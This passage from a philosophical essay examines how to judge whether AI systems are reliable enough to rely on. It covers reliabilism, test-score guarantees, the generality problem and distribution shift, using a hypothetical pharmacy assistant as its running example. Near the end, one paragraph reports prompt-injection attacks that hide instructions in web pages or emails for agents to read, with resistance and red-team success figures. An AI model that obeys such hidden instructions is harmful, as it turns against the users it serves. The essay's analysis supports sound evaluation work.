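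Indicators of the second kind show how far the algorithm incorporates the concepts and theories of its field. BenevolentAI, for example, used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that picks out the same drug by analysing data without any of this knowledge. He thinks researchers would not be justified in believing its output until they had fitted it into what they knew about the disease and run clinical trials.

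The third kind is social. After BenevolentAI's developers announced their result, other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The developers accepted this limit. According to Durán, debates like this one settle how much evidence an output needs and which errors researchers in a field will tolerate.

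A pharmacist could look for all three kinds of indicator in her assistant: its results on past queries, whether it represents how the body breaks down drugs, and what other pharmacists have reported about it. But they would not give her a numerical estimate of its reliability. Durán says that the importance of each indicator varies with the context, and he leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. Two pharmacists could agree about every indicator and still disagree about whether the assistant is right 98% or 89% of the time.

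It is also unclear whether the indicators are evidence of reliability or a further requirement for justified belief. Durán's main example of an unreliable algorithm is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 for area under the ROC curve on more than 1,850 identity photographs. Durán treats this score as an accuracy of about 95%, but it is strictly the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen person from the criminal group above a randomly chosen person from the other group. He denies that the score justifies believing that a given person is a criminal, because the network implements no theory of crime and facial features are no basis for such a belief.

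Goldman's theory makes this verdict hard to defend if the accuracy is real. If the network were right 95% of the time about the people the police used it on, the process would yield mostly true beliefs, and process reliabilism would count them as justified. If the indicators are only evidence of reliability, the missing theory is a reason to expect lower accuracy on other photographs, and Durán himself doubts that the score would stay as high on a larger and more diverse set. If the indicators are requirements, two equally accurate models can differ in whether they justify belief, and the theory is no longer purely reliabilist. The evidential reading is more useful to a pharmacist, who cares about missing pharmacology because it makes wrong answers more likely.

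### Rare but serious errors

A success rate counts all errors equally. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of computational science, argued in a 2020 talk that this makes reliabilism the wrong theory for neural networks. As Durán reports it, his objection concerns "SIS-errors" (statistically insignificant but serious errors), which are egregious enough to undermine the claim that an algorithm is reliable but too rare to alter its success rate. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then badly misidentifies one innocent person. Humphreys held that this single error is enough reason to stop judging the program reliable.

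If the pharmacy assistant declared a notoriously fatal drug combination safe, that one additional error in 10,000 would reduce its accuracy only from 97.6% to 97.59%. A pharmacist who heard a colleague say the same thing would stop consulting him, and not necessarily because of the harm. Durán treats these errors as a problem of justification and says that no moral or political characteristic necessarily defines them. Humphreys explained that a serious enough error can undermine the belief that an agent knows what it is talking about.

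Suppose a sound assistant would make this mistake once in 100,000 queries, while an assistant with a corrupted table for a whole class of drugs would make it once in 100. Suppose also that the pharmacist initially thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the table is corrupted. The mistake is a thousand times more likely if the table is corrupted, so after seeing it once she should raise her estimate of that chance to about two in three. The assistant's success rate has hardly changed, but she should now expect far more errors on that class of drugs. On this interpretation, Humphreys's objection works against the frequency reading but much less well against the propensity reading, because an extraordinary error can be strong evidence about a propensity.

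Durán offers four replies, depending on where the error came from. If the error was random, he counts it as bad luck and still considers the algorithm reliable. To check whether it was random, he proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions and treating an identical error in independent runs as strong evidence of a systematic fault. This test works poorly for models whose answers vary from run to run. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer to a query one time in five has a systematic fault, but a single rerun will not repeat the dangerous answer 80% of the time.

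His other three replies deal with systematic errors. When conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their judgement that the algorithm is reliable until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm. When people have relied on the wrong indicator, they must give it up once a better one becomes available and undermines it. When an indicator is missing, the relevant community has to supply what the technical checks lack. Durán illustrates this last case with NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Checking her medical history would have exposed the mistake.

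Each of these is sensible advice once someone has found an error, but none of them helps Kathryn's doctor decide whether to rely on the score before anyone has noticed the problem with pets. Durán concedes that his conditions will probably not cover every case. He is more persuasive when he argues that Humphreys's standard is too strict. All algorithms make mistakes, some of them serious, so a rule that stops counting a system as reliable after a single serious error would eventually disqualify almost every system in wide use.

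The last reply also depends on a community that can tell good outputs from bad, an assumption Grote and colleagues had already criticised in an earlier version of the theory. That version had four safeguards: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Grote and colleagues object that the last two presuppose a field with well-established standards of evidence, and machine learning often unsettles those standards. For example, people disagree about how much weight judges should give to algorithmic risk scores. If experts must vouch for a model while they are still arguing over how to assess it, computational reliabilism may presuppose the understanding of the model's trustworthiness that it was meant to provide.

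The 2025 version is still open to this charge wherever it relies on debate and expert acceptance. The charge has much less force against tests that compare outputs with independently established facts, since whether two drugs interact, for example, does not depend on what pharmacists have agreed to think of the assistant. In their revision of the theory, Schmidt and Blatt address the separate question of what the individual user has to know.

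### What a test score proves

For test cases drawn at random from future uses and not used to choose the model, Grote and colleagues describe a guarantee. Before the testers draw their sample, the probability that the success rate will differ appreciably from the model's true accuracy is below some small number ε. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a value for it. For a sample of *N* cases and a difference of δ or more:

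ε = 2e^(−2*N*δ²)

Whatever a model's accuracy, 18,445 test cases are enough to keep the chance that its measured accuracy is off by a percentage point or more below 5%. For a margin of two points, 4,612 cases are enough. Models that are nearly always right need fewer cases because their results vary less by chance, so 10,000 queries were enough to measure the pharmacy assistant's accuracy to within about 0.3 points.

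The guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular result. Any given sample may be unrepresentative, and testers can't tell this from the score. Confidence in a test score is thus a case of process reliabilism. The tester is justified in believing the score because the method used rarely produces scores that are far off.

The guarantee fails if developers use the same test cases to choose a model and to measure its accuracy. Suppose they build twenty versions of the assistant, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and test them all on the same 500 queries. Some will score above 95% by chance, and some below. If the scores vary independently, the best of the twenty will score about 96.8% on average, and developers who publish that figure will overstate its accuracy by nearly two points without cheating. Grote and colleagues say that a test set can be used only once. They also point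 out that developers cannot use data held back for testing to find a better model.

It may be difficult to establish that test cases are new to a large language model. Grote and colleagues ask whether one can test a model on unseen data when its training data included virtually the whole internet. An assistant that has memorised the answers in a public textbook of drug interactions will do well on questions from that book. Queries that pharmacists sent after the model's training ended would be a better test, as long as they resemble those the assistant will receive in future. If they do not, as at the clinic, there is a distribution shift and the guarantee no longer holds.

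### How many trials each standard needs

If a model's true reliability is *r* and trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is *r*^*n*. For *r* = 0.99, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 trials. A tester who sees a model pass all 299 trials can therefore claim 99% reliability at 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a reliability of 99% or less would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. For 99.9% reliability the tester needs 2,995 trials, and each additional nine requires about ten times as many.

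Failures do not rule out the claim, but they increase the number of trials needed to support it:

| Failures observed | Trials needed for 99% | Trials needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If she plans for 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a model that is exactly 99% reliable has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true reliability of 99.5% would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few failures would pass such a model more often.

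Trials that are not independent provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times. If the assistant always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the 300 trials count as only 30, and a perfect score supports a reliability of about 90.5% instead of 99%. For partial dependence, survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten versions of each question and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials are equivalent to about 55, which is too few to support even 95% reliability, since that takes 59 trials without a failure.

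Independence depends on how the tester draws the cases. Even if a single outdated record causes the same wrong answer a hundred times a month, a test that samples queries at random from that month's traffic remains valid, because the error tends to make up the same share of the sample as of the traffic.

A conditional guarantee requires different evidence, because no number of successes can establish it, although one confirmed failure while the presupposed conditions hold refutes it. If the assistant copied 7,000 records without a mistake, a tester could say with 95% confidence that it miscopies fewer than about one in 2,300. That would still allow three wrong answers a month at the pharmacy. To show that copying errors cannot happen, someone would have to examine the copying program and prove that it returns whatever the record contains.

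Testing alone is an impractical way to establish very high reliability. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including a software architect who works on driver-assistance systems. His target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the system would have to run for about 300 million hours, or roughly 34,000 years, without failing. A million cars driving continuously could accumulate those hours in under two weeks, but only if the manufacturer first put the unproven system on the road. The architect said his field does not yet have the tools or methods to make a proper case for the safety of such systems.

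### What a single success rate conceals

All these calculations assume that each trial either succeeds or fails and that the distribution of uses is known. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that neither assumption holds for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance the websites and instructions it will encounter. They therefore measure four features of an agent's behaviour that a success rate leaves out.

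They use the word "reliability" for these features and keep it separate from accuracy. What they call accuracy is closer to statistical reliability.

The study first circulated in February 2026, and the version Rabanser and colleagues presented at a conference that summer covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover models released after mid-2026. The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. They used a subset of 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 tasks from τ-bench in which agents deal with a simulated airline's customers. They excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and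 asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

| Feature | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task had the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Outcomes varied between runs for all models; smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survived tool failures, format changes and rewording | Nearly all of it survived tool failures and format changes; the effect of rewording differed widely between models |
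| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matched the success rate, and whether it was higher for successes than for failures | The match improved in recent models; the ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong refunds and charges were the most common violation |

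The main finding is that 24 months of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in an overall reliability score, which averages the first three features. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The way the researchers built the score may partly explain this. Two of the three robustness measures, which together make up two ninths of the score, were already close to their maximum for most models and could hardly rise. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one set of tools and prompts for each. The 130 trials from five runs of 26 tasks are far from independent. The results for individual features are more informative than the gap between the accuracy and reliability trends.

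Consistency is the clearest example of what a success rate can leave out. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts, but agent A always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, while agent B has a 60% chance of completing any task on any attempt. If each task is run five times, agent A succeeds all five times on 60% of tasks, and agent B on only about 8%. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. Agent A scores 1. Agent B scores 0.04 over many runs, but would average about 0.23 with only five runs per task, because small samples make an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is.

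People who work with agent A can learn which tasks to leave to it. They cannot do this with agent B, even though it will complete about 99% of tasks at least once in five attempts. A defence-industry architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed is content with agents like this, which can try a hundred times until they reach a result within an acceptable margin. That works if a person or a tool, such as a proof checker, can recognise an acceptable result. A pharmacist who gets five conflicting answers and has no way to check them gains nothing from the extra attempts. Agent A's consistency does not make its answers correct either, because it will repeat its mistakes however often she asks.

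Confidence scores could help her if they were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An aviation software lead in the same interviews complained of outputs that are right eight times out of ten when nobody can tell which two are wrong. If an agent with that success rate reported 80% confidence every time, its confidence would match its success rate perfectly, but he still couldn't tell which outputs were wrong. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence scores distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

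Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score for a reason close to Humphreys's. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. Reporting violations separately lets a user set a limit on serious errors without treating a single one as proof that the whole system is unreliable. However, another language model judged what counted as serious, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability is open to question.

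## Which uses count when reliability is measured

The pharmacy assistant answers 97.6% of all queries correctly, but only 90% of those about unusual combinations. When a pharmacist asks about an unusual combination, the answer belongs to both groups. If the bar is 95%, she may rely on the answer when reliability is measured over all queries, but not when it is measured only over queries about unusual combinations. She can't use a reliability figure to decide whether to rely on an answer until someone specifies which cases the figure covers and gives a reason for choosing them.

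### One answer, many success rates

Process reliabilism faces the same kind of difficulty, known as the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a repeatable type of process can have a success rate, and those events belong to many types at once. Smith is using vision, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. People are generally bad at the last of these because most solid obstructions are opaque. A reliabilist has to say which type determines whether her belief is justified.

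Conee and Feldman hold that a solution to the generality problem must follow a general rule, give defensible verdicts, and pick out process types without first judging how good the believer's evidence is. They think the prospects of finding one are "worse than bleak". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman has replied that people assess processes all the time without such a rule. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can conclude that her technique is fairly reliable, even if he cannot describe it. That seems right, but that figure covers the shots she usually takes at her local gym, so it would be a poor guide to her chances from the halfway line.

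A reliabilist who has chosen a process type must still decide which runs to count. Conee and Feldman provisionally adopt William Alston's suggestion to count runs across a wide range of "situations of the sort we typically encounter". Frise, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, points out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist must also say which years count. A pharmacist whose AI assistant was updated last week has to decide whether last year's record still counts.

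The reference class problem in statistics is closely related. A reference class is the group whose frequency one applies to an individual case, and every case belongs to many groups. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors may use different reference classes and so arrive at different numbers without any of them making a mistake.

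Always using the narrowest class that fits the case is impractical because smaller classes provide less evidence. If the assistant gets 810 of 900 unusual combinations right, its accuracy on such queries is 90%, give or take about two points. If only 20 of those queries involve the drug the pharmacist is asking about, and 18 of the answers are right, the rate is still 90%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The narrowest class contains only her own query, for which there is no record.

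A figure can also be accurate for a whole class and badly wrong for part of it. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. If the assistant labeled every answer "97.6% likely to be right", these predictions would be calibrated on the pharmacy's 10,000 queries, because they would add up to 9,760, the number of correct answers. On the 900 queries about unusual combinations, they would add up to about 878, but only 810 of those answers are right.

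### Why "all possible inputs" is too wide

Reliabilists have usually assumed that every run of a process counts. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that this cannot be right for beliefs based on AI systems. He imagines a user who cannot see a photograph and believes whatever an image-recognition program reports about it. His argument runs as follows:

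1. A belief is justified only if the process that produced it is reliable.
2. Over all possible inputs, virtually every machine-learning model is unreliable.
3. Some beliefs that people form by simply accepting a model's output are justified.
4. So the reliability that matters for justification is reliability over a smaller range of inputs.

Buijsman supports premise 2 by pointing out that many possible images are nonsense, such as pure static, and that image classifiers rarely have an "I don't know" option. Classifiers also fail on realistic pictures. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues tested a vision model on vehicles in different poses, and it misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. It recognised a motor scooter in its usual pose with full confidence, but classified one doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

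Even these figures depend on a choice of weights. Static dominates the set of all possible images only if every arrangement of pixels counts equally, and the 97% figure gives an overturned bus the same weight as an upright one. "All possible inputs" is therefore one more population, and it does not resemble anyone's actual use. The point about nonsense is also weaker for chatbots. Most possible strings of characters are gibberish, but a chatbot can arguably respond to them correctly by saying that it does not understand.

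Buijsman supports premise 3 by pointing out that the vision models that make these mistakes do rather well in self-driving cars on highways. A critic of reliabilism could accept premises 2 and 3 and reject premise 1. But for a standard of reliance, premise 2 is enough to rule out counting all possible inputs, because a standard that virtually no model can meet does not help users tell good models from bad ones.

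### Narrowing the process instead

One could keep counting every run but describe the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the program about upright vehicles". Its success rate over all its runs equals the broad process's success rate over upright vehicles. Buijsman objects that the existing rules for describing processes do not produce this narrow description.

Most of these rules depend on what happens in the believer's mind. Juan Comesaña classifies processes by the evidence on which a belief rests, and here the evidence is always that the program gave that answer. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson rely on how ordinary people describe the way someone reached a belief. Jönsson showed people clips of characters drawing conclusions and found that the viewers converged on the same verbs. Ordinary people would presumably say that the user believed the program, whatever was in the photograph.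 Jack Lyons classifies processes by the algorithm they follow and by psychological variables that systematically affect it. A scooter's position in a picture the user cannot see has no such effect on her.

Buijsman adds that the model itself follows the same steps for every input. That may be true of a single neural network, but the pharmacy assistant copies some answers from records and generates the rest. If the machine's computation is part of the process, Lyons's rule would separate copied answers from generated ones. It would still group routine queries with unusual combinations, because the same model answers both.

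James Beebe's rule does produce narrow types. He starts with processes that solve the same kind of problem, using the same algorithm and the same cognitive architecture. He then divides them by any factor that affects how often they yield true beliefs. A factor F is statistically relevant to a process A if:

P(true | A and F) ≠ P(true | A)

The relevant type is the broadest one that contains the belief and that no statistically relevant factor can divide further.

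Dutant and Olsson object that such types shrink until they contain only true beliefs or only false ones. In an example from Lyons, someone who does not know how to multiply adds the two numbers instead. For positive whole numbers, *m* + *n* equals *m* × *n* only if (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) = 1, so the method works only for 2 × 2. It gives one right answer in a trillion over pairs of numbers up to a million, one in a hundred over pairs up to ten, and one in four over pairs up to two. Each restriction changes the success rate and is therefore statistically relevant, so the division continues until it reaches "adding when both numbers are 2", which is always right. By Beebe's rule, the person's belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is then justified.

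This is the same fault as defining a guarantee's conditions by listing the queries that the assistant happened to answer correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Kampa has proposed a variant of Beebe's rule to avoid it. Buijsman doubts that anyone can find a principled way to admit some statistically relevant factors and exclude others. His own approach needs a safeguard too, since a range of evaluation containing only 2 × 2 would be just as bad. He requires that the range have some minimum size and that people choose it without looking at where the process succeeds.

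### Counting cases in other possible worlds

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, instead widen the range by counting cases across many possible worlds. Their argument, as Buijsman recounts it, concerns two people in a region full of barn facades, where all the yellow buildings happen to be real barns. Athena has long experience of recognising barns, but she mistakes many of the facades for real ones. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that every yellow building is a barn.

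In this region, Fortuna's method works very well and Athena's does not. Henderson and Horgan still judge that only Athena's beliefs are justified, because her method would succeed in a wide range of environments, while Fortuna's succeeds only where barns are yellow.

Peter Graham replies that this demands too much of perception. Some birds recognise mates by beak colour alone, which works in their habitat but would fail in many others. He thinks Fortuna's method is inadequate because it is reliable only by luck, so a process must be non-accidentally reliable but need not work everywhere.

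Accidental reliability matters to a model's users mostly because it may not last. If a program had learned to call yellow buildings barns, its users would make no more mistakes than if it had learned what a barn is, until somebody painted a facade yellow. Success across many worlds is therefore better evidence that a tool will keep working when its surroundings change than that its next answer here will be right.

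### Normal and typical conditions

Another option is to count only cases where conditions are normal. In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring reliability in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit people's general beliefs about what the world is like. Beddor (2026) reports two objections in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. These beliefs might be unjustified, or they might contradict each other, in which case there may be no normal worlds.

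A more promising approach defines normal conditions by what a process is for. On Larry Wright's analysis, the heart's function is to pump blood, since hearts exist because they pump blood and the pumping results from their existence. In *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), Graham applies this idea to belief, arguing that a process entitles someone to a belief if it is working properly and its function is to form true beliefs reliably. Normal conditions are those in which the process acquired that function. In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (2020), Graham argues that such a process confers warrant even outside normal conditions, if it is reliable within them. People deceived by a demon can therefore still have warrant for believing what they seem to see.

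Graham's account may be right about the demon's victims, but it would be a bad rule for relying on models. Buijsman thinks the account also covers AI systems, because developers train them to minimise error. Suppose every query at a clinic arrives garbled, and the assistant gets 60% of them wrong. Under this account, its users would still have warrant to rely on it, as long as it was working properly and was reliable on the clean queries it was built for.

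Normal conditions are also hard to define for an AI system. If they are conditions like those in the training data, they may leave out ordinary situations. Researchers found that a few strips of tape on a stop sign could make a vision model read it as a sign for a higher speed limit. Buijsman thinks the training data is at fault there, rather than the conditions on the street. If normal conditions are instead the ones that the designers intended, they depend on how ambitious the designers were. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could handle many more tasks than its developers had probably expected. It would be odd if users were wrong to rely on the model for a task it does well just because its developers hadn't expected it to do that task.

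Jarrett Leplin calls a method reliable if it would never produce false beliefs in normal conditions, which is close to a conditional guarantee. Christensen (2007), in *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism*, asks what the normal conditions are for trusting the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. If they require only that experts write the articles and editors check the facts, occasional errors will still get through, so the encyclopaedia is not reliable by this definition. If they also require the article to be correct, the guarantee is trivial, and a Ouija board would pass the same test if its users presupposed that it was right. Leplin can exclude the board by requiring that normal conditions usually hold. But if those conditions include correctness, this only means that the encyclopaedia is usually right, which is a claim of statistical reliability.

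Normal conditions, meaning the conditions a system is for, can be very different from typical conditions, the ones it encounters most often. A smoke alarm is for detecting fires, which happen on very few days. An alarm with a dead battery is always silent, so it is right on almost every day but fails whenever there is a fire. Similarly, if 3% of drug queries concern dangerous combinations, a program that answers "yes" to everything is right 97% of the time. It meets a 95% standard without ever detecting a danger, and its success rate is only 0.6 percentage points below the pharmacy assistant's.

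Counting only uses under normal conditions can also mislead. Nobody designed the assistant for garbled queries, but they make up a tenth of the clinic's traffic. Excluding them would raise its measured accuracy at the clinic from 89.1% to 94.6%, but staff would still be sending them and getting wrong answers.

### Accuracy for different groups

A process's typical cases can include groups on which it performs very differently. Christensen notes that he is excellent at recognising his wife's face and much worse at recognising his students, especially early in the semester. If "recognising faces" is one method and every use of it counts, his mistakes about students could make his belief that his wife is in the room unjustified. He finds this counterintuitive, because when he looks at his wife he responds to the features that make him so reliable about her. But there is no obvious line between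 the two cases, because he knows other people to every degree in between.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a similar pattern in commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. According to Buijsman, accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group with the worst results, with gaps of up to 34.4 percentage points. He calls the lowest figure close to chance, which is a little harsh, since guessing would be right about half the time. These results are not evidence about current products, but they show how much a single average can hide.

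If a program that classifies people on camera is right 99% of the time for one group and 65.3% for another, its overall accuracy depends on the proportion of each group among the people it classifies. If 90% are from the first group, overall accuracy is 95.6%. Under a 95% standard, users may then rely on every classification, including those for the second group, about a third of which are wrong. If the groups are equal in size, overall accuracy falls to 82.2%, and under the same standard users may not rely even on the classifications for the first group, which are still right 99% of the time.

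Buijsman uses this case to argue against measuring reliability under either normal or typical conditions. All these faces are normal, and all are typical of the population on which people used the programs. He thinks users could still form justified beliefs about the faces of white men, since the developers had trained the programs mainly on such faces and the programs' accuracy on them was no accident.

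### Similar inputs and similar contents

Buijsman's own proposal is to count cases that resemble the one at hand. If the input is a white man's face, the range consists mainly of other white men's faces. He suggests measuring resemblance with a distance function and gives an example that Wachter and colleagues developed for data such as loan applications:

distance(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

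Here *x*ₖ is the value of variable *k*, such as age or income, and MADₖ is its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. Dividing by MADₖ keeps income from outweighing age just because incomes are larger numbers. If the deviation is 10 years for age and £10,000 for income, two applicants who differ by 5 years and £5,000 are at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Only plausible changes to the input count, so a face with a third eye is excluded. If the range of inputs were too narrow, covering only 2 × 2, adding would count as a reliable way to multiply. If it were too wide, a young bird's ability to recognise its parents would depend partly on how it reacts to cardboard cut-outs. Buijsman compares the idea to safety, but an error in a similar case does not by itself remove justification.

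Buijsman also restricts the range of cases by the content of the belief. A vision model may be good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising printers, as Wong and colleagues found in 2021. If the output is "hammer", the relevant cases are those where the model reports a hammer and those where a hammer is present. He includes the latter so that missed hammers count against the model.

Counting missed cases makes sense for judging how well a model detects something, but less sense for deciding whether to believe a particular output. Suppose 200 of the pharmacy's 2,000 routine queries concern dangerous combinations. The assistant correctly warns about 115 of them and wrongly approves the other 85. It also warns about 5 safe combinations, which brings the total to 90 errors. Of its 120 warnings, 95.8% are right. On Buijsman's range, the 85 missed dangers count too, so the success rate is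 115 out of 205, or 56%. The missed dangers are a serious defect, but they should affect how far a pharmacist trusts a "yes" rather than a warning, because the assistant gave no warning in those cases.

The barn cases also have an awkward consequence because the range depends on similarity, not location. Fortuna's beliefs count as unjustified if barns of other colours are similar enough to fall within the range. Athena's count as justified if the region of fake barns is small, but not if it is large and varied enough to fill the whole range. Buijsman accepts that Athena's justification depends on the region's size.

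He still wants reliability over the range to be non-accidental, but he leaves a full account of that to future work. He suggests that calibration through learning or training makes reliability non-accidental. This does not clearly exclude a program trained on thousands of photographs from Fortuna's region. The program would learn that yellow buildings are barns, and it would succeed there because of its training. Without a definition, we cannot say whether it is non-accidentally reliable or is in Fortuna's position.

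### Which prompts are similar

Buijsman's distance function suits inputs made up of separate variables, such as age and income. The input to a language model is text, and changing a few letters can change the correct answer. Hydroxyzine, for example, is an antihistamine, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Questions worded quite differently can also mean the same thing. Comparing meanings instead of letters is more sensible, but the rewording tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that some models' accuracy depends on how a question is worded. The model may therefore treat prompts differently even when they mean the same thing to the user.

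A chatbot's input often includes earlier messages, documents and the developer's instructions. Two prompts may therefore share thousands of words and be nearly identical by most simple measures of distance, even though they end with different questions.

The choice of which uses to count can change the verdict. Suppose the pharmacist asks about hydroxyzine and a rarely prescribed drug, and no record matches. If nine in ten queries about hydroxyzine have a matching record, and the model gets 90% of the others right, the assistant's accuracy is 99% on queries about hydroxyzine but 90% on unusual combinations. Her query resembles both groups, and Buijsman's proposal doesn't determine which resemblance matters more.

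One could look at past errors to learn which prompts a model treats alike. Höltgen cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's suggestion that people may have to learn what counts as similar from their inductive practice, instead of using similarity to guide it. But grouping prompts by where a model fails seems to break Buijsman's rule that one must choose the range independently of the model's success. Taken far enough, such grouping would lead back to Beebe's problem.

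Developers can avoid choosing groups based on which answers turned out to be right by using one set of queries to form the groups and a new set to measure accuracy within them. If they notice that the assistant does badly when no record matches, they can define a group by that feature, which they can record before anyone checks the answer, and count errors on next month's queries. A group that just happened to contain many errors would show ordinary accuracy on the new queries. This method doesn't produce a single correct way to judge which queries are similar.

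### Two verdicts on the same answer

If each of the assistant's four kinds of query is treated as one group of similar cases, the two ways of counting give these verdicts at a 95% bar:

| Kind of query | Accuracy on similar queries | Reliance allowed, counting similar queries | Reliance allowed, counting all pharmacy queries (97.6%) | Reliance allowed, counting all clinic queries (89.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
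| Copied from a record | 100% (if the records are right and current) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Routine, answered by the model | 95.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unusual combination | 90% | No | Yes | No |
| Garbled | 40% | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a pharmacist works at a pharmacy in the morning and a clinic in the afternoon. She sends the same routine query at both and gets the same answer. If reliability is measured across all queries at each site, she may rely on the answer in the morning but not in the afternoon, because other people at the clinic send harder queries. Those queries do not make her answer more likely to be wrong. Counting only similar queries gives her the same verdict at both sites. It would let users rely on 9,000 answers at the pharmacy and 5,000 at the clinic, including 90 wrong answers at each site.

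The deployment-wide figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know how many errors to expect in a month. She still needs separate figures if some errors do more harm than others. Höltgen proves that predictions give the correct total of benefits and harms if they are calibrated on each set of cases with the same stakes. Suppose an error about an unusual combination does ten units of harm and any other error does one. If the manager applies the pharmacy's overall error rate of 2.4% to every query, she will expect about 434 units of harm a month. The actual figure is 1,050, because 90 of the 240 errors concern unusual combinations.

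The pharmacist can use the figures for similar queries only to the extent that she can tell different kinds of query apart. She can usually tell when a combination is unusual or when she has garbled a name, but not whether an answer was copied or generated. So she has to treat copied and routine answers as one group, and answers in that group are right 99% of the time at the pharmacy and 98.2% at the clinic.

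## When actual use differs from the tests

The clinic's accuracy of 89.1% was easy to calculate because the example gave the clinic's mix of queries and kept the assistant's error rate on each kind the same. A clinic that buys a real tool usually has only a score from someone else's test. Distribution shift can make that score misleading, and its various causes affect the score differently.

### How a test result stops applying

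The inputs a tool receives can be of familiar kinds but in new proportions. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a hospital whose neighbourhood becomes wealthier, so its patients have a different mix of diseases from the one in the model's training data. A celebrity's diagnosis with a rare condition can have a similar effect, because many more people then ask their doctors about it.

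In other cases the inputs look the same but the right answers change. As Grote and colleagues point out, the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated so much that many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. At the pharmacy, a "yes" that was correct yesterday can be wrong today because a regulator has issued a new warning about the drug.

The model itself may change, because developers update it to keep up with such shifts. Using the model can also affect the events it predicts, which researchers call performativity. If a forecast of rising infections leads a government to impose a lockdown, infections may not rise, and a sound forecast will then look like a mistake in the records. The same happens when a hospital model warns about a patient and staff treat that patient in time.

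Someone may also craft inputs to mislead a model. One common method, prompt injection, hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's own tests. The security firm Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 curated attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. An average over ordinary queries is a poor guide to how a model will perform against someone who can pick the worst input and keep trying.

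Some models are more vulnerable to shift than users would expect from their test scores. Grote and colleagues mention models that learn to classify diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. Such a model can do very well on test images from one hospital and fail at another that annotates its images differently.

### A new mix of queries

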